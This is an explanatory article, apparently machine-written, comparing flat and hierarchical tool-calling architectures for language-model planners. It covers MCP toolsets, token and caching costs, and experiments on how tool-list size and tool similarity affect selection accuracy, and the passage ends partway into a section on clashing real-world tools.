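# Flat and hierarchical tool calling in large language model planners

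## What flat and hierarchical tool calling are

A large language model only produces text, but tool calling lets it use other software. The model writes a request to run a function, a program runs the function, and the model receives the result. A tool is any function called this way, such as a web search, a database query or a command that sends an email. Many tasks take more than one call, so some part of the system has to decide which call comes next and when the task is done. A language model that does this is called a planner.

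In a flat architecture, one planner sees all the tools and makes every call itself. A hierarchical architecture splits the choice of tools, or the work of calling them, into levels. Interest in hierarchies has risen as toolsets have grown from a handful to hundreds. Advocates of hierarchies argue that a planner makes too many mistakes when it has many tools and a long task. That argument combines several claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

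### The tool-calling loop

A tool definition contains a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts. *Define tools*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the example of `get_weather`, a tool that takes a location and, optionally, a choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The model receives only the definition, not the tool's code, so Anthropic recommends describing each tool in at least three or four sentences.

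An application (the program that sits between the user, the model and the tools) then runs a loop:

1. The application sends the model the user's request together with the tool definitions. The model's provider inserts the definitions into the system prompt, the block of instructions ahead of the conversation, so for the model they are more text to read.
2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as `get_weather` with "San Francisco, CA".
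3. The application runs the function. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it.
4. The application appends the call and its result to the conversation and sends the model everything again, definitions included.
5. The model reads the longer conversation and either requests another call, which returns the loop to step 3, or writes its final answer.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same steps in different words. Providers run some tools, such as web search, on their own servers, in which case the application takes no part in steps 3 and 4. A single reply can also contain several calls, which reduces the number of round trips. In both cases, the model still chooses each tool and fills in its arguments.

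Tool definitions, calls and results all take up room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at one time. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* lists all three among the tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text) that customers pay for.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey, put the loop into symbols. At step $t$ the planner picks an action $a_t$ from the set

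$$\mathcal{A} = \{(d,u) : d \in \mathcal{D},\ u \in \mathcal{U}_d\} \cup \{\text{Finish}(y)\},$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of tools, $\mathcal{U}_d$ is the set of valid arguments for tool $d$, and $\text{Finish}(y)$ ends the task with the answer $y$. The tool returns feedback $f_t$, and the history the planner works from grows by one entry. Leaving out a separate term for what the planner observes of its surroundings, that is

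$$h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, f_t),$$

with $\oplus$ meaning "append". The full sequence of calls and results in one attempt is the trajectory, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the action space.

The action space consists of calls, not tools. A single tool with a free-text argument allows more possible calls than anyone could list. Anthropic advises developers to merge related tools, such as combining `create_pr`, `review_pr` and `merge_pr` (three operations on a proposed code change) into one tool with an `action` argument. This leaves two fewer tools on the list, but by the formal definition the planner can still make the same calls.

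### The flat architecture

A flat architecture is this loop with nothing added. *HTAA* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) defines it as one in which the planner selects directly from all available tools and schedules each call explicitly. The loop also returns every tool result to the planner unchanged.

That last feature is the main advantage of flat designs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compare single-agent systems, where one model perceives, plans and acts in one sequential loop, with systems of several models. In a single-agent system, every step has access to the full prior history. Models that share the work have to compress what they know into messages to one another, which loses some information. A single-agent system is not always flat, though, because a lone planner that searches a catalogue for its tools no longer sees all of them.

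### How toolsets reached the hundreds

Planners used to have few tools because connecting each one took work. A developer who wanted a model to read a calendar had to write an integration for that model and that calendar, and another for each new pair. In November 2024 Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that replaces these one-off integrations. The owner of a product runs an MCP server, which offers the product's functions as tools. An application that supports the protocol gets the list of tools from the server and sends it the model's calls.

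Developers adopted MCP quickly. Within a year they had built thousands of servers and, according to Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, were routinely building agents with "hundreds or thousands of tools across dozens of MCP servers". Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year, and more than 950 servers in Claude's directory.

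Under this arrangement, toolsets grow a whole server at a time, because most applications load every definition a server offers, whether or not the task needs it. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a setup of five servers with 58 tools: 35 for the code-hosting site GitHub, 11 for the chat service Slack, and 12 for three monitoring products. No one person designs the combined list. The Model Context Protocol specification calls for unique tool names only within a single server, so two servers may each offer a tool named `search`. The application must then tell them apart, for example by adding a server identifier before each tool's name. The server's own name is not a reliable identifier, because two servers may share one.

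An invented case on the same pattern will make the later comparisons concrete. An office assistant has 200 tools, 20 for each of 10 products. A user asks it to set up a contract-renewal meeting with a customer, which takes 12 calls, three in each of four products:

- in the customer database, find the customer's record, read the contract and list the contacts;
- in the calendar, look up free times, create the meeting and reserve a room;
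- in the document store, copy an agenda template, fill in the contract terms and share the file;
- in the email program, find the last thread with the customer, draft a reply and send it.

Later calls depend on earlier ones. The meeting has to take place before the contract expires, and the planner learns the expiry date from the second call. The agenda goes to contacts whose names come from the third. In a flat design, the planner has 200 tool definitions in its context when it chooses each of the 12 calls, and by the end its conversation also contains 12 raw results.

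### Three things that go by the name "hierarchical"

Xu and colleagues complain that people in this field use terms such as tool calling, tool retrieval and orchestration loosely. "Hierarchical" is also used loosely, and can refer to levels in what the planner can see, in how much a single call does, or in who makes the decisions.

Tool routing organizes the tool list into levels, so the planner first picks a category or runs a search and only then receives the definitions of a few tools. OpenAI lets developers group tools into namespaces, such as billing and shipping, and hold back their definitions until the model searches for them. Anthropic offers a similar search tool, which returns matching tools and expands them into full definitions. With routing by product, the office assistant's planner would see ten product names, pick the calendar, and get 20 definitions instead of 200. It would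 still make all 12 calls and read all 12 raw results. It would also have to make four extra choices, one for each product it uses, and could fail in a new way, because it cannot call a tool that the routing step did not return.

A composite tool adds a level of hierarchy by running a fixed sequence of other calls as one step. Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* gives the example of `create_issue_from_thread`, which replaces four tools that fetch a discussion thread, parse its messages, create an issue and link an attachment. OpenAI also advises combining functions that always run one after another. Ordinary code runs the sequence, so no model makes decisions between the calls. The planner sees only what the programmer chose to return, which usually excludes the intermediate results. For the office assistant, one composite tool per product would cut 12 calls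 to four, but replacing the twelve original tools with these composites would still leave 192 tools in the list.

In a closely related approach, which Anthropic calls programmatic tool calling, the planner itself writes a short script that makes several tool calls, and only the script's output enters the planner's context. A script that works can then be saved as a reusable function, which makes it a composite tool.

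Sub-agents create a hierarchy by dividing decisions between models. A sub-agent is a second model with its own tools and context, which the planner calls as though it were a tool. In this exchange, called a hand-off, the planner sends an instruction ("find a time before the contract expires and reserve a room"), and the sub-agent runs its own loop and returns a summary. In Anthropic's implementation, the planner receives only the sub-agent's final message, not its intermediate calls and results. If the database sub-agent's summary leaves out the expiry date, the planner may schedule the meeting too late without any sign that something is missing.

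Here, "sub-agents" means specialists that a planner calls for bounded jobs while staying in charge. OpenAI calls this arrangement "agents as tools". In its *Orchestration and handoffs*, a "handoff" instead transfers control to a specialist model, which then takes over the conversation.

For the 12-call task, with one composite tool or one sub-agent per product, the designs compare as follows.

| Design | Options the planner sees | Planner's own choices | Choices by other models | What the planner reads |
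|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 200 tools | 12 calls | none | 12 raw results |
| Tool routing | 10 products, then 20 tools | 4 products and 12 calls | none | 12 raw results |
| Composite tools | 192 tools | 4 calls | none | 4 combined results |
| Sub-agents | 10 sub-agents | 4 hand-offs | 12 calls | 4 summaries |

Routing and sub-agents both involve 16 choices, compared with 12 in the flat design. They differ in which model makes the choices and what is in its context at that point. Real systems also mix the designs. For example, Huang and colleagues put some tools behind sub-agents and let the planner call the simple ones directly.

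### The argument for hierarchy

Huang and colleagues make the case for hierarchy in a few sentences of their introduction. Taken apart, it has four premises.

1. The action space grows with the toolset.
2. A larger action space makes each choice worse.
3. Errors in single choices accumulate over a sequence of calls.
4. A hierarchy removes more error than it adds.

They state the first outright and name "error accumulation" as the main defect of flat designs. They mostly take the second for granted, arguing that a growing action space and long sequences of calls increase the "planning burden" and so lead to accumulating errors, without separately claiming that a model chooses worse from a longer list. They support the fourth with an analogy to human organizations, where the person at the top delegates the detailed work, and with their experiments. Delegation hides the tools' detailed outputs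 from the planner, which they acknowledge, and much of their method consists of training the planner to cope with that.

Each kind of hierarchy depends on different assumptions. Tool routing shortens the list of tools but not the sequence of calls, so it can improve accuracy only if models choose worse from longer lists. If a model chooses as well from 200 tools as from 20, routing the office assistant by product only adds four chances for error. Composite tools shorten the sequence but not the list, so they would help even if list length made no difference, provided that errors accumulate from call to call. Sub-agents shorten both for the planner, but the 12 calls still have to be made, and the total error includes mistakes by the sub-agents and in the hand-offs.

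Huang and colleagues also object that flat designs waste effort, because tools with overlapping functions return overlapping results and the planner has to read them all. That may well be true, but it is an argument about efficiency, and a design can be more efficient without being more accurate. Their evidence also fits some of the four premises better than others. The paper opens with the problem of hundreds of tools, but the DiDi dataset at the center of its experiments has a little over 15, with about ten used in an average task. Such tasks can show how a planner handles a long sequence of calls, but they provide little evidence about how it handles a long list of tools.

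## What grows when tools are added

Huang and colleagues write that as a toolset grows, "the action space expands rapidly". The rate of growth depends on which of four quantities one counts: the options at each step, the possible sequences of calls, the text of the definitions, or the pairs of tools that a model could confuse. The table compares a small assistant with 20 tools to the office assistant with 200, on a task of 12 calls. It assumes 500 tokens per definition, which is near the middle of the measured figures below.

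| Quantity | Formula for N tools and T calls | 20 tools | 200 tools | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools to choose from at each step | N | 20 | 200 | 10 times |
| Possible sequences of 12 calls | N to the power T | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10²⁷ | a trillion times |
| Tokens of definitions in each request | 500 × N | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 times |
| Pairs of tools | N(N − 1)/2 | 190 | 19,900 | 105 times |

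### Options at each step

The size of the action space is a sum over tools of the number of valid sets of arguments each one accepts. Leaving aside the option to finish,

$$|\mathcal{A}| = \sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}} |\mathcal{U}_d|.$$

If every tool accepts $m$ sets of arguments, this comes to $N \times m$, which grows linearly with the number of tools.

Arguments usually add far more to the size of the action space than tools do. If the office assistant's room-booking tool takes one of 25 rooms, one of 16 start times and one of 5 days, it allows 2,000 different calls, ten times the number of tools on the list. A planner with a few flexible tools can therefore have a larger action space than a planner with hundreds of narrow ones.

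As with merged tools, the list can shrink while the possible calls stay roughly the same. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has an interface with 2,594 operations. According to Cloudflare's *Code Mode*, the company's MCP server offers two tools, one that searches the operations and one that runs code the model writes to call them. The planner can still reach every operation, but the definitions take about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than a million if each operation were a separate tool.

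### Possible sequences of calls

With 200 tools and 12 calls, there are 200¹², or about 4 × 10²⁷, possible sequences of calls, before counting arguments. Jia and Li (2026) argue in *AutoTool*, a paper on more efficient tool selection, that a model has to "implicitly navigate this enormous space".

A planner in the tool-calling loop makes 12 choices among 200 tools and reads the result of each call before making the next choice. It does not try the 4 × 10²⁷ possible sequences one after another. Many of those sequences would also work, because the order of some calls doesn't matter. For example, the office assistant can look up free times before or after it copies the agenda template.

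The effect of the exponent also looks smaller on a logarithmic scale. Picking one of 200 equally likely tools takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits of information, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Picking one of 20 takes 4.3 bits. Over 12 calls, the totals are 92 and 52 bits. A planner that knew nothing about which tool was likely would therefore need less than twice as much information for the larger toolset, even though there are a trillion times as many possible sequences.

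Real planners know a good deal about which tool is likely. Jia and Li measured how much the previous calls alone reveal. They ran an agent that alternates written reasoning with actions (the "ReAct" pattern) in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, and collected 322 trajectories with 6,014 calls. They then computed the entropy of the next tool, which is the average uncertainty in bits:

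$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the next tool is tool $i$. Raising 2 to the power $H$ converts the result into an effective number of choices, meaning the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty.

| What is known about earlier calls | Entropy of the next tool | Effective choices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.50 bits | about 11 |
| The previous tool | 2.52 bits | about 6 |
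| The previous two tools | 1.93 bits | about 4 |

After `go_to`, the agent called `look_around` 88.7% of the time. When each call is conditioned on the previous tool, the entropies imply about 2.5 billion typical sequences of 12 calls, out of 4 × 10¹⁵ possible with a toolset of this size.

Jia and Li measured a small tool set. Their significance test for the first drop in entropy has 361 degrees of freedom, or 19², which corresponds to 20 tools. The number of effective choices fell from 20 to 11, 6 and 4 in a simulated laboratory whose actions naturally follow one another, so the result does not show that a planner with 200 office tools would also have four.

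The last figure is probably too low even for ScienceWorld. With 20 tools there are 400 possible pairs of previous tools, so 6,014 calls leave few observations for most pairs, and small samples make behavior look more regular than it is. The second drop is 0.59 bits, but a rough calculation from the test's 3,914 degrees of freedom suggests that chance would produce almost half a bit even if the call before last made no difference. Chance accounts for only about 0.04 bits of the drop from 11 to 6.

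For a larger toolset, Jia and Li analyzed 15,980 trajectories from ToolBench, a benchmark built on real web services. The trajectories use 1,595 different tools, so the maximum entropy is 10.64 bits. After removing immediate repeats, they measured an entropy of 3.62 bits for the next tool given the previous one, or about 12 effective choices. That is about twice the number for the smaller toolset, with eighty times as many tools. The two measurements aren't directly comparable, though, because 1,595 tools have about 2.5 million possible ordered pairs, which makes the sparse-data problem much worse here. The true figure is likely higher.

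A predictable choice can also be wrong. The trajectories include the agent's mistakes, and an agent stuck in a loop would have very low entropy. Jia and Li's own system, AutoTool, skips the model and uses past call sequences to pick the next tool when the pattern is strong enough. In a simulated household, it had learned that `open` tends to follow `go to`, so it tried to open a sink basin, which has no lid.

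AutoTool's results show that some choices don't need a planner's full reasoning. On ScienceWorld, it cut the average number of model calls per task from 23.3 to 17.8, while progress through the task's sub-goals barely changed, from 0.716 to 0.708. Jia and Li capped automatic choices at 30% of all actions and did not allow two in a row. Arguments were harder to predict than tools. AutoTool mostly filled them in by copying from earlier calls, and the resulting calls succeeded about half the time on ScienceWorld and 28% of the time in the household simulation. The entropy figures cover only the choice of tool, so they understate the uncertainty in a complete call.

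Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, also measure tool selection in bits, but reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They compare the chance that a selection step includes at least one useful tool with the chance that a random selection would. For a system that shows the model all 58 of its tools, four of them useful, the advantage over random selection is practically zero, which they call "collapse". The arithmetic is right, but it describes the step that decides which tools to show, not the planner's later choice among them. Showing every tool involves no selection, so it cannot do better than random selection. The result also doesn't depend on the total number of tools. Their indicator of collapse is the number of tools shown, times the number of useful ones, divided by the total. When a flat design shows all its tools, this equals the number of useful ones,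 whether the list has 20 entries or 500.

### Tokens of tool definitions

The cost in text is easier to measure. The application resends the definitions with every request because a language model keeps nothing in between, as *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) notes. For N tools of $c$ tokens each and a task of T calls, the definitions add up to

$$N \times c \times (T + 1)$$

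tokens, with one extra request for the final answer.

The size of $c$ varies widely. Anthropic gives token counts for its five-server setup of 58 tools. Cloudflare gives them for its own interface, with complete schemas and with only the required arguments.

| Toolset | Source | Tools | Tokens | Tokens per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Anthropic | 11 | 21,000 | 1,900 |
| GitHub | Anthropic | 35 | 26,000 | 740 |
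| All five servers | Anthropic | 58 | 55,000 | 950 |
| Cloudflare, complete schemas | Cloudflare | 2,594 | 1,170,000 | 450 |
| Cloudflare, required arguments only | Cloudflare | 2,594 | 244,000 | 94 |

Slack's 11 tools take almost as much room as GitHub's 35, so the number of tools is a poor guide to the amount of text. A developer can often save more by shortening long schemas than by removing tools. Anthropic's *Tool search* gives a lower general estimate of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for 50 tools, or 200 to 400 per tool.

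Some companies' tool definitions have used far more tokens than those in the 58-tool case. Anthropic has seen definitions take up 134,000 tokens in its own systems before optimization. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) reports that every session at the payments company PayPal began with 140,200 tokens of tool schemas, 70% of a 200,000-token context window, until the company added a search step.

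Most single servers have far fewer than 200 tools. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working servers from a public list and found 2,766 tools. The median server had 8, the largest had 300, and about one in twenty had 46 or more. An assistant could reach 200 tools with 25 servers of median size or with a few large ones.

At 500 tokens per tool, the office assistant's 200 definitions take 100,000 tokens. Arranging one meeting takes 13 requests, one for each of the 12 calls and one for the final answer, so the model processes 1.3 million tokens of definitions. At 950 tokens per tool, as in Anthropic's example, the total would be about 2.5 million.

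Whether the definitions fit in the context window depends on the model. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens for models such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 200,000 for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. The office assistant's 100,000 tokens would fill half of the smaller window and a tenth of the larger one, while Cloudflare's complete catalogue would not fit in either.

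### What prompt caching saves

Prompt caching makes those 1.3 million tokens much cheaper than they look. Providers store the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. Tool definitions suit caching because they come first in the prompt and rarely change during a task.

According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each reuse costs a tenth of the normal price on most models and less on the newest ones. Claude Opus 5.5 charges 4 dollars per million input tokens, 5 dollars to store them and 20 cents to reuse them. Without caching, the office assistant's definitions would cost 5.20 dollars per task. With caching, they cost 50 cents to store on the first request and 24 cents in total to reuse on the next 12, which adds up to 74 cents, or 86% less.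 The cost still rises in proportion to the number of tools.

Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured savings of this order. They gave four models a 10,000-token system prompt and research questions that required repeated web searches, and ran 40 sessions per model for each caching strategy. The best strategy for each model cut costs by 41% to 80%. With a 50,000-token prompt, caching reduced the cost on GPT-5.2 from 25 cents to 3 cents. The time before the model began to reply fell by much less, between 6% and 31% in the main experiment. Their long prompt contained instructions rather than hundreds of tools, but both sit at the start of the request, and caching works the same way for both.

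Caching has limits that matter more as toolsets grow. The stored text expires after five minutes without use, unless the developer pays twice the normal input price to store it for an hour. If the user takes ten minutes to approve the draft email, the application may have to pay to store all 100,000 tokens again. Changing a tool definition also invalidates everything stored after it, including the conversation, so connecting an eleventh product halfway through a task is expensive. Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* describes one exception. Definitions that a model finds through search are added to the conversation, which leaves the stored text before them intact.

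Caching also leaves all 200 tool definitions in the context window at every step, and they take up as much room as before. If a long list makes the model's choices worse, caching will not help.

### Pairs of tools that could be confused

Adding a tool to a list of N creates N new pairs, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tools. The office assistant's 200 tools form 19,900 pairs. The contract-renewal task uses only 12 of these tools, which take part in about 2,300 pairs. At any one step, the right tool has 199 possible rivals, a number that grows linearly as tools are added. The number of pairs describes how many mix-ups are possible across all the tasks that users might bring.

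Very few of these pairs are likely to cause trouble, since no model should mistake a tool that reserves a room for one that reads a contract. The pairs that matter have similar names or descriptions, such as Anthropic's example of `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Anthropic reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names.

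The number of confusable pairs depends on which tools a developer adds as well as how many. If one pair in a hundred were confusable, a toolset of 20 would contain about two such pairs and a toolset of 200 about 199, but the share is not fixed. If each of the office assistant's ten products has its own `search` tool, those ten tools form 45 confusable pairs. Connecting a second calendar product would add one near-duplicate for each of the first calendar's 20 tools, while connecting a weather service might add none. Two toolsets of 200 can therefore have very different risks of confusion, and the total number of pairs is only an upper limit on the number of confusable ones.

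## Does a longer tool list make each choice worse?

The second premise in the argument for hierarchy is that a planner chooses worse from a long list of tools than from a short one. The usual measure is selection accuracy, the share of individual decisions in which the model picks the right tool.

*LongFuncEval* (2025), a study of tool calling in long contexts, reviewed earlier work and found many papers that acknowledged the difficulty of large tool catalogues but none that systematically measured it. One earlier experiment had shown that a search engine for tools gets worse as the catalogue grows, but that result does not cover a flat design, which involves no search.

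### Three causes that grow together

Adding tools to a list usually changes three things at once. The planner has more options, more of those options resemble one another, and the definitions make the context longer. If the number of options makes choices worse, the simplest remedy is to shorten the list. If the cause is similarity, clearer names and descriptions may be enough, and if it is context length, shorter schemas may be enough.

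An experiment can separate the causes only if it holds two of them still while the third varies.

| What the experimenter does | Number of options | Similarity | Length of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds unrelated tools | more | same | longer |
| Adds look-alikes | more | higher | longer |
| Swaps distinct tools for look-alikes | same | higher | same |
| Lengthens every definition | same | same | longer |
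| Adds unrelated tools and shortens every definition to compensate | more | same | same |

Adding random tools from a real catalogue brings in both unrelated tools and look-alikes, so a drop in accuracy could come from any of the three causes. The user's request also has to stay the same. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) gave a model the same question, word for word, with no tool, with one tool that the question does not need, and with that tool after an earlier call to it in the same conversation, so a change in the answer cannot come from a change in the question.

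### Li's experiments with 5 to 200 skills

*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) tests the effect of list size most directly. A skill is an entry with a short description and a set of instructions. The model read a list of skills and a request, then replied with the identifier of one skill. The selected skill was not run, so the experiment measures only selection.

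Li built a pool of 200 synthetic skills covering eight domains, such as mathematics, coding and translation. Each domain has five subtypes, and each subtype has five skills that differ in how specific they are. Li drew libraries of different sizes at random from this pool and generated requests to match skills in each library. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, chose a skill for each request, with three random seeds for each condition.

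Both models were right more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills. Accuracy fell steadily beyond 30 skills and reached about 20% at 200. Li fitted this curve to the results:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{\alpha}{1 + (N/\kappa)^{\gamma}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of skills, $\alpha$ is the accuracy with a short list (about 0.97), $\kappa$ is the size at which accuracy falls to half of $\alpha$, and $\gamma$ sets how steeply it falls. The fitted $\kappa$ was 91.8 skills for GPT-4o-mini and 83.5 for GPT-4o. Li's theory also subtracts a penalty for similarity between skills, but the fitted curve leaves that term out, so $\kappa$ includes any effect of similarity.

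Li's fitted curve falls without a sudden break, although Li describes the result as a phase transition, in which accuracy stays stable up to a critical size and then drops sharply. For GPT-4o, the curve gives an accuracy of about 67% at 50 skills, 42% at 100 and 28% at 150. The half-accuracy point is a poor guide to a safe size because about half of all choices are wrong by then, and Li warns against reading it as the point where the decline begins.

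The design of the pool could also explain the curve. Suppose a model always finds the right category and then guesses among the skills in it. On average, it would get one skill right per category in the library, so its accuracy would be the number of categories present divided by the number of skills. With all 200 skills, that is 40 out of 200, or 20%. With 100 skills drawn at random, about 39 of the 40 categories are present, so accuracy would be about 39%.

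| Skills in the library | Li's curve, GPT-4o-mini | Li's curve, GPT-4o | Right category, then a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 72% | 67% | 61% |
| 100 | 45% | 42% | 39% |
| 150 | 29% | 28% | 27% |
| 200 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The guessing model never confuses two categories, however many there are, so a longer list lowers its accuracy only by adding similar skills. It still comes within about ten percentage points of the fitted curves everywhere. (Measured accuracy at 20 skills was about 95%, higher than the curves.) The size experiment therefore can't show that the number of options matters in itself. Skills in the same category so alike that the request didn't settle which one was right would also explain why GPT-4o did no better than the smaller model. This remains a conjecture, because Li designed each request to have one clear answer.

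Li also varied similarity directly. For each base skill, such as `calculate_sum`, Li added zero, one or two competitors with similar descriptions but different operations, such as `compute_average`. With no competitors, the models made no mistakes, even with 20 skills on the list. One competitor per skill cut accuracy by 7 to 30 points, and two cut it by 17 to 63. With ten base skills and two competitors for each, GPT-4o was right 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%, slightly above the 33% expected from guessing among three similar skills.

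In the cleanest comparison, scores were 18 to 30 points lower with a list of ten skills and their ten competitors than with a list of 20 distinct skills. Both lists had 20 entries and were about the same length, so similarity between skills explains the gap. But Li tested no more than 20 distinct skills. A list of 200 distinct skills would have shown whether the number of skills alone does harm at the sizes that worry advocates of hierarchy.

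Li also tested length by putting each skill's full instructions into the prompt, at about 30, 100 or 300 tokens per skill. Instruction length hardly affected accuracy at any library size from 10 to 150 skills. Using 50 skills with 300-token instructions adds 15,000 tokens, the same as 150 skills with 100-token instructions, but accuracy was much lower with 150 skills, so length does not explain the decline. The longest prompts contained about 45,000 tokens of instructions, less than half of the office assistant's 100,000 tokens of definitions. Li concedes that the instructions came from templates and may have been too uniform to distract a model.

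### Longer lists and newer models

The sharp decline in Li's experiment does not carry over to other tool lists, even for the same model. *JTPRO* (Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and two later models on 121 requests from the tool-calling dataset ToolACE, with the tool list padded to 536 and then 1,036 tools. Li's curve for GPT-4o-mini, extended to 536 tools, predicts an accuracy of about 4%, but *JTPRO* measured 64%. Extrapolating a fitted curve this far is risky, and the two tests use different requests and prompts. Still, a gap this wide means that the number of tools alone is a poor predictor of how accurately a model will choose.

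Doubling the list did make all three models worse, by different amounts:

| Model | 536 tools | 1,036 tools | 536 tools, rewritten text | 1,036 tools, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.8% | 61.1% | 75.3% | 75.1% |
| o3-mini | 70.8% | 58.9% | 76.2% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5 | 73.0% | 67.7% | 82.3% | 78.7% |

Every column uses the same requests, which strengthens the comparison, but there are few of them, so GPT-5's 5.4-point drop amounts to six or seven requests. Its overall success, which also requires the right arguments, barely changed (62.7% to 62.4%), while o3-mini's fell from 59.5% to 51.3%. When they called the right tool, all three models filled in arguments about as accurately with 1,036 tools as with 536, so the longer list mainly affected selection.

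The last two columns show results for the method Ghoshal and colleagues propose, in which a model studies failed calls on training examples and rewrites both the general instructions and the descriptions of the tools involved. With 536 tools, it changed 55 descriptions. Every model was more accurate with the rewritten text and 1,036 tools than with the original text and 536, so the rewriting raised accuracy by more than the extra 500 tools lowered it. Part of the gain came from better general instructions. GPT-5 reached 77.2% at 536 tools with only new general instructions from an existing optimizer, about halfway from its original score to its score with the descriptions rewritten too.

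Some of the remaining errors may not be real errors. In one example, the original descriptions did not distinguish `get_all_countries` from `get_countries_list`. Under the rewritten descriptions, the model should use the second tool for requests about investing and the first for everything else. A rule like this mainly records which tool is labeled correct in the dataset. If both tools return a usable list of countries, choosing the "wrong" one would do no harm.

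Ghoshal and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on two toolsets other than ToolACE, and its accuracy did not fall steadily as the list grew. It selected the right tool 94% of the time from 124 synthetic business tools, 73% from the 536 ToolACE tools, and 84.5% from 1,138 tools in a test where each request needs about three tools. The content of the list and the difficulty of the requests evidently matter more than the number of tools. With the 1,138 tools, GPT-5 got whole requests right only 28.8% of the time, mostly because of wrong arguments, which a shorter list would not obviously fix.

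*MCPAgentBench* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) tests much shorter lists. Each of its 178 tasks comes with the tools it needs plus distractors, some unrelated and some easy to confuse with the right tools. Scores for DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-235B fell slightly as the list grew, though DeepSeek-V3.2 did a little better with 20 tools than with 10. The score covers the whole task and requires calls to be made in the right order or in parallel, so it mixes planning errors with selection errors. Because the lists mix both kinds of distractor, it is also impossible to separate the effect of the number of tools from the effect of their similarity.

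People also cite *Beyond Static Tools* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) for the premise. It tested three older models with libraries of 100, 250 and 500 scientific functions and described a "Tool Overload Phenomenon". But the models always saw only the three functions that a search step had retrieved, so a larger library made the search harder without lengthening the list the model chose from. The results were also mixed. Across three models, four subjects and two search methods, accuracy fell in 18 of the 24 comparisons between 100 and 500 functions and rose in six, mostly by a few points.

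All the models in these tests of list size date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not establish how the best models of late 2026 handle hundreds of tools. Improvement between model generations has been uneven. In the ToolACE test, GPT-5 beat the two earlier models at both list sizes, but it lost more accuracy than GPT-4o-mini when the list doubled.

### Choosing between look-alikes

Similar tools cause errors even on very short lists. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) used lists of six tools, one correct and five distractors. With distinct distractors, models trained to follow instructions made too few mistakes to study, so the experimenters drew distractors from families of near-synonyms, such as several weather tools.

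Tools can also compete without having similar names. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) describes a test set of 100 synthetic tools with several kinds of distractor. Some are near-duplicates, such as `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`. Others are related but wrong, such as `create_event` when the user wants to change an existing event, or premature, such as `update_event` before the planner knows the event's identifier. Clearer wording might help with `create_event`, but avoiding the premature call depends on how well the planner keeps track of the task.

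What a planner does when more than one tool fits the request is a separate question, which Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested on newer models in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* In August and September 2026, they gave two, three or five tools that did the same job to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The tools differed in one respect at a time: the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the arguments. They rotated the order of the tools and switched off the models' extended reasoning or kept it to a minimum.

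Differences in the arguments had the largest and most consistent effect. Renaming an email tool's `to` argument to `recipient_id` cut the tool's share of choices from an expected half to between 1% and 10%. Renaming it to `receiver` left the share at 35% to 51%. The models seem to have treated `recipient_id` as an internal code, which the request did not supply. They also chose tools with separate arguments more often than tools that packed the same information into one object.

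When two tools for placing an order differed only in name, all five models picked whichever came first in 92% to 100% of trials. None of these choices was an error, since either tool could do the job, but they show that a planner often chooses between equivalent tools by their position in the list.

An explicit requirement in the request usually outweighed a tool's position in the list. In one test, only one of two email tools could copy in another recipient. When the request asked for a copy, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it came second. But when that tool also had an argument named `recipient_id`, three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials, although the other tool could not copy anyone in. The misleading argument name produced more errors in this two-tool list than doubling a list of 500 tools did in the ToolACE test.

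If the office assistant had a second calendar product, it would have two near-identical `create_event` tools. A request to set up a meeting with a customer would not mention which calendar to use, and the planner would probably pick the first tool on the list. Cutting the list to the two calendars' 40 tools would not solve this problem, but adding a sentence to each tool's description about whose meetings belong in that calendar might.

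### How often real tools clash

How much harm look-alike tools do depends on how many of them real toolsets contain. Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (September 2025) reports a survey of 1,470 MCP servers from two public registries. The researchers built a program that starts each server, catalogues its tools and tries to call them. They use the term "tool-space interference" for cases where tools that work well separately make an agent less effective when combined.

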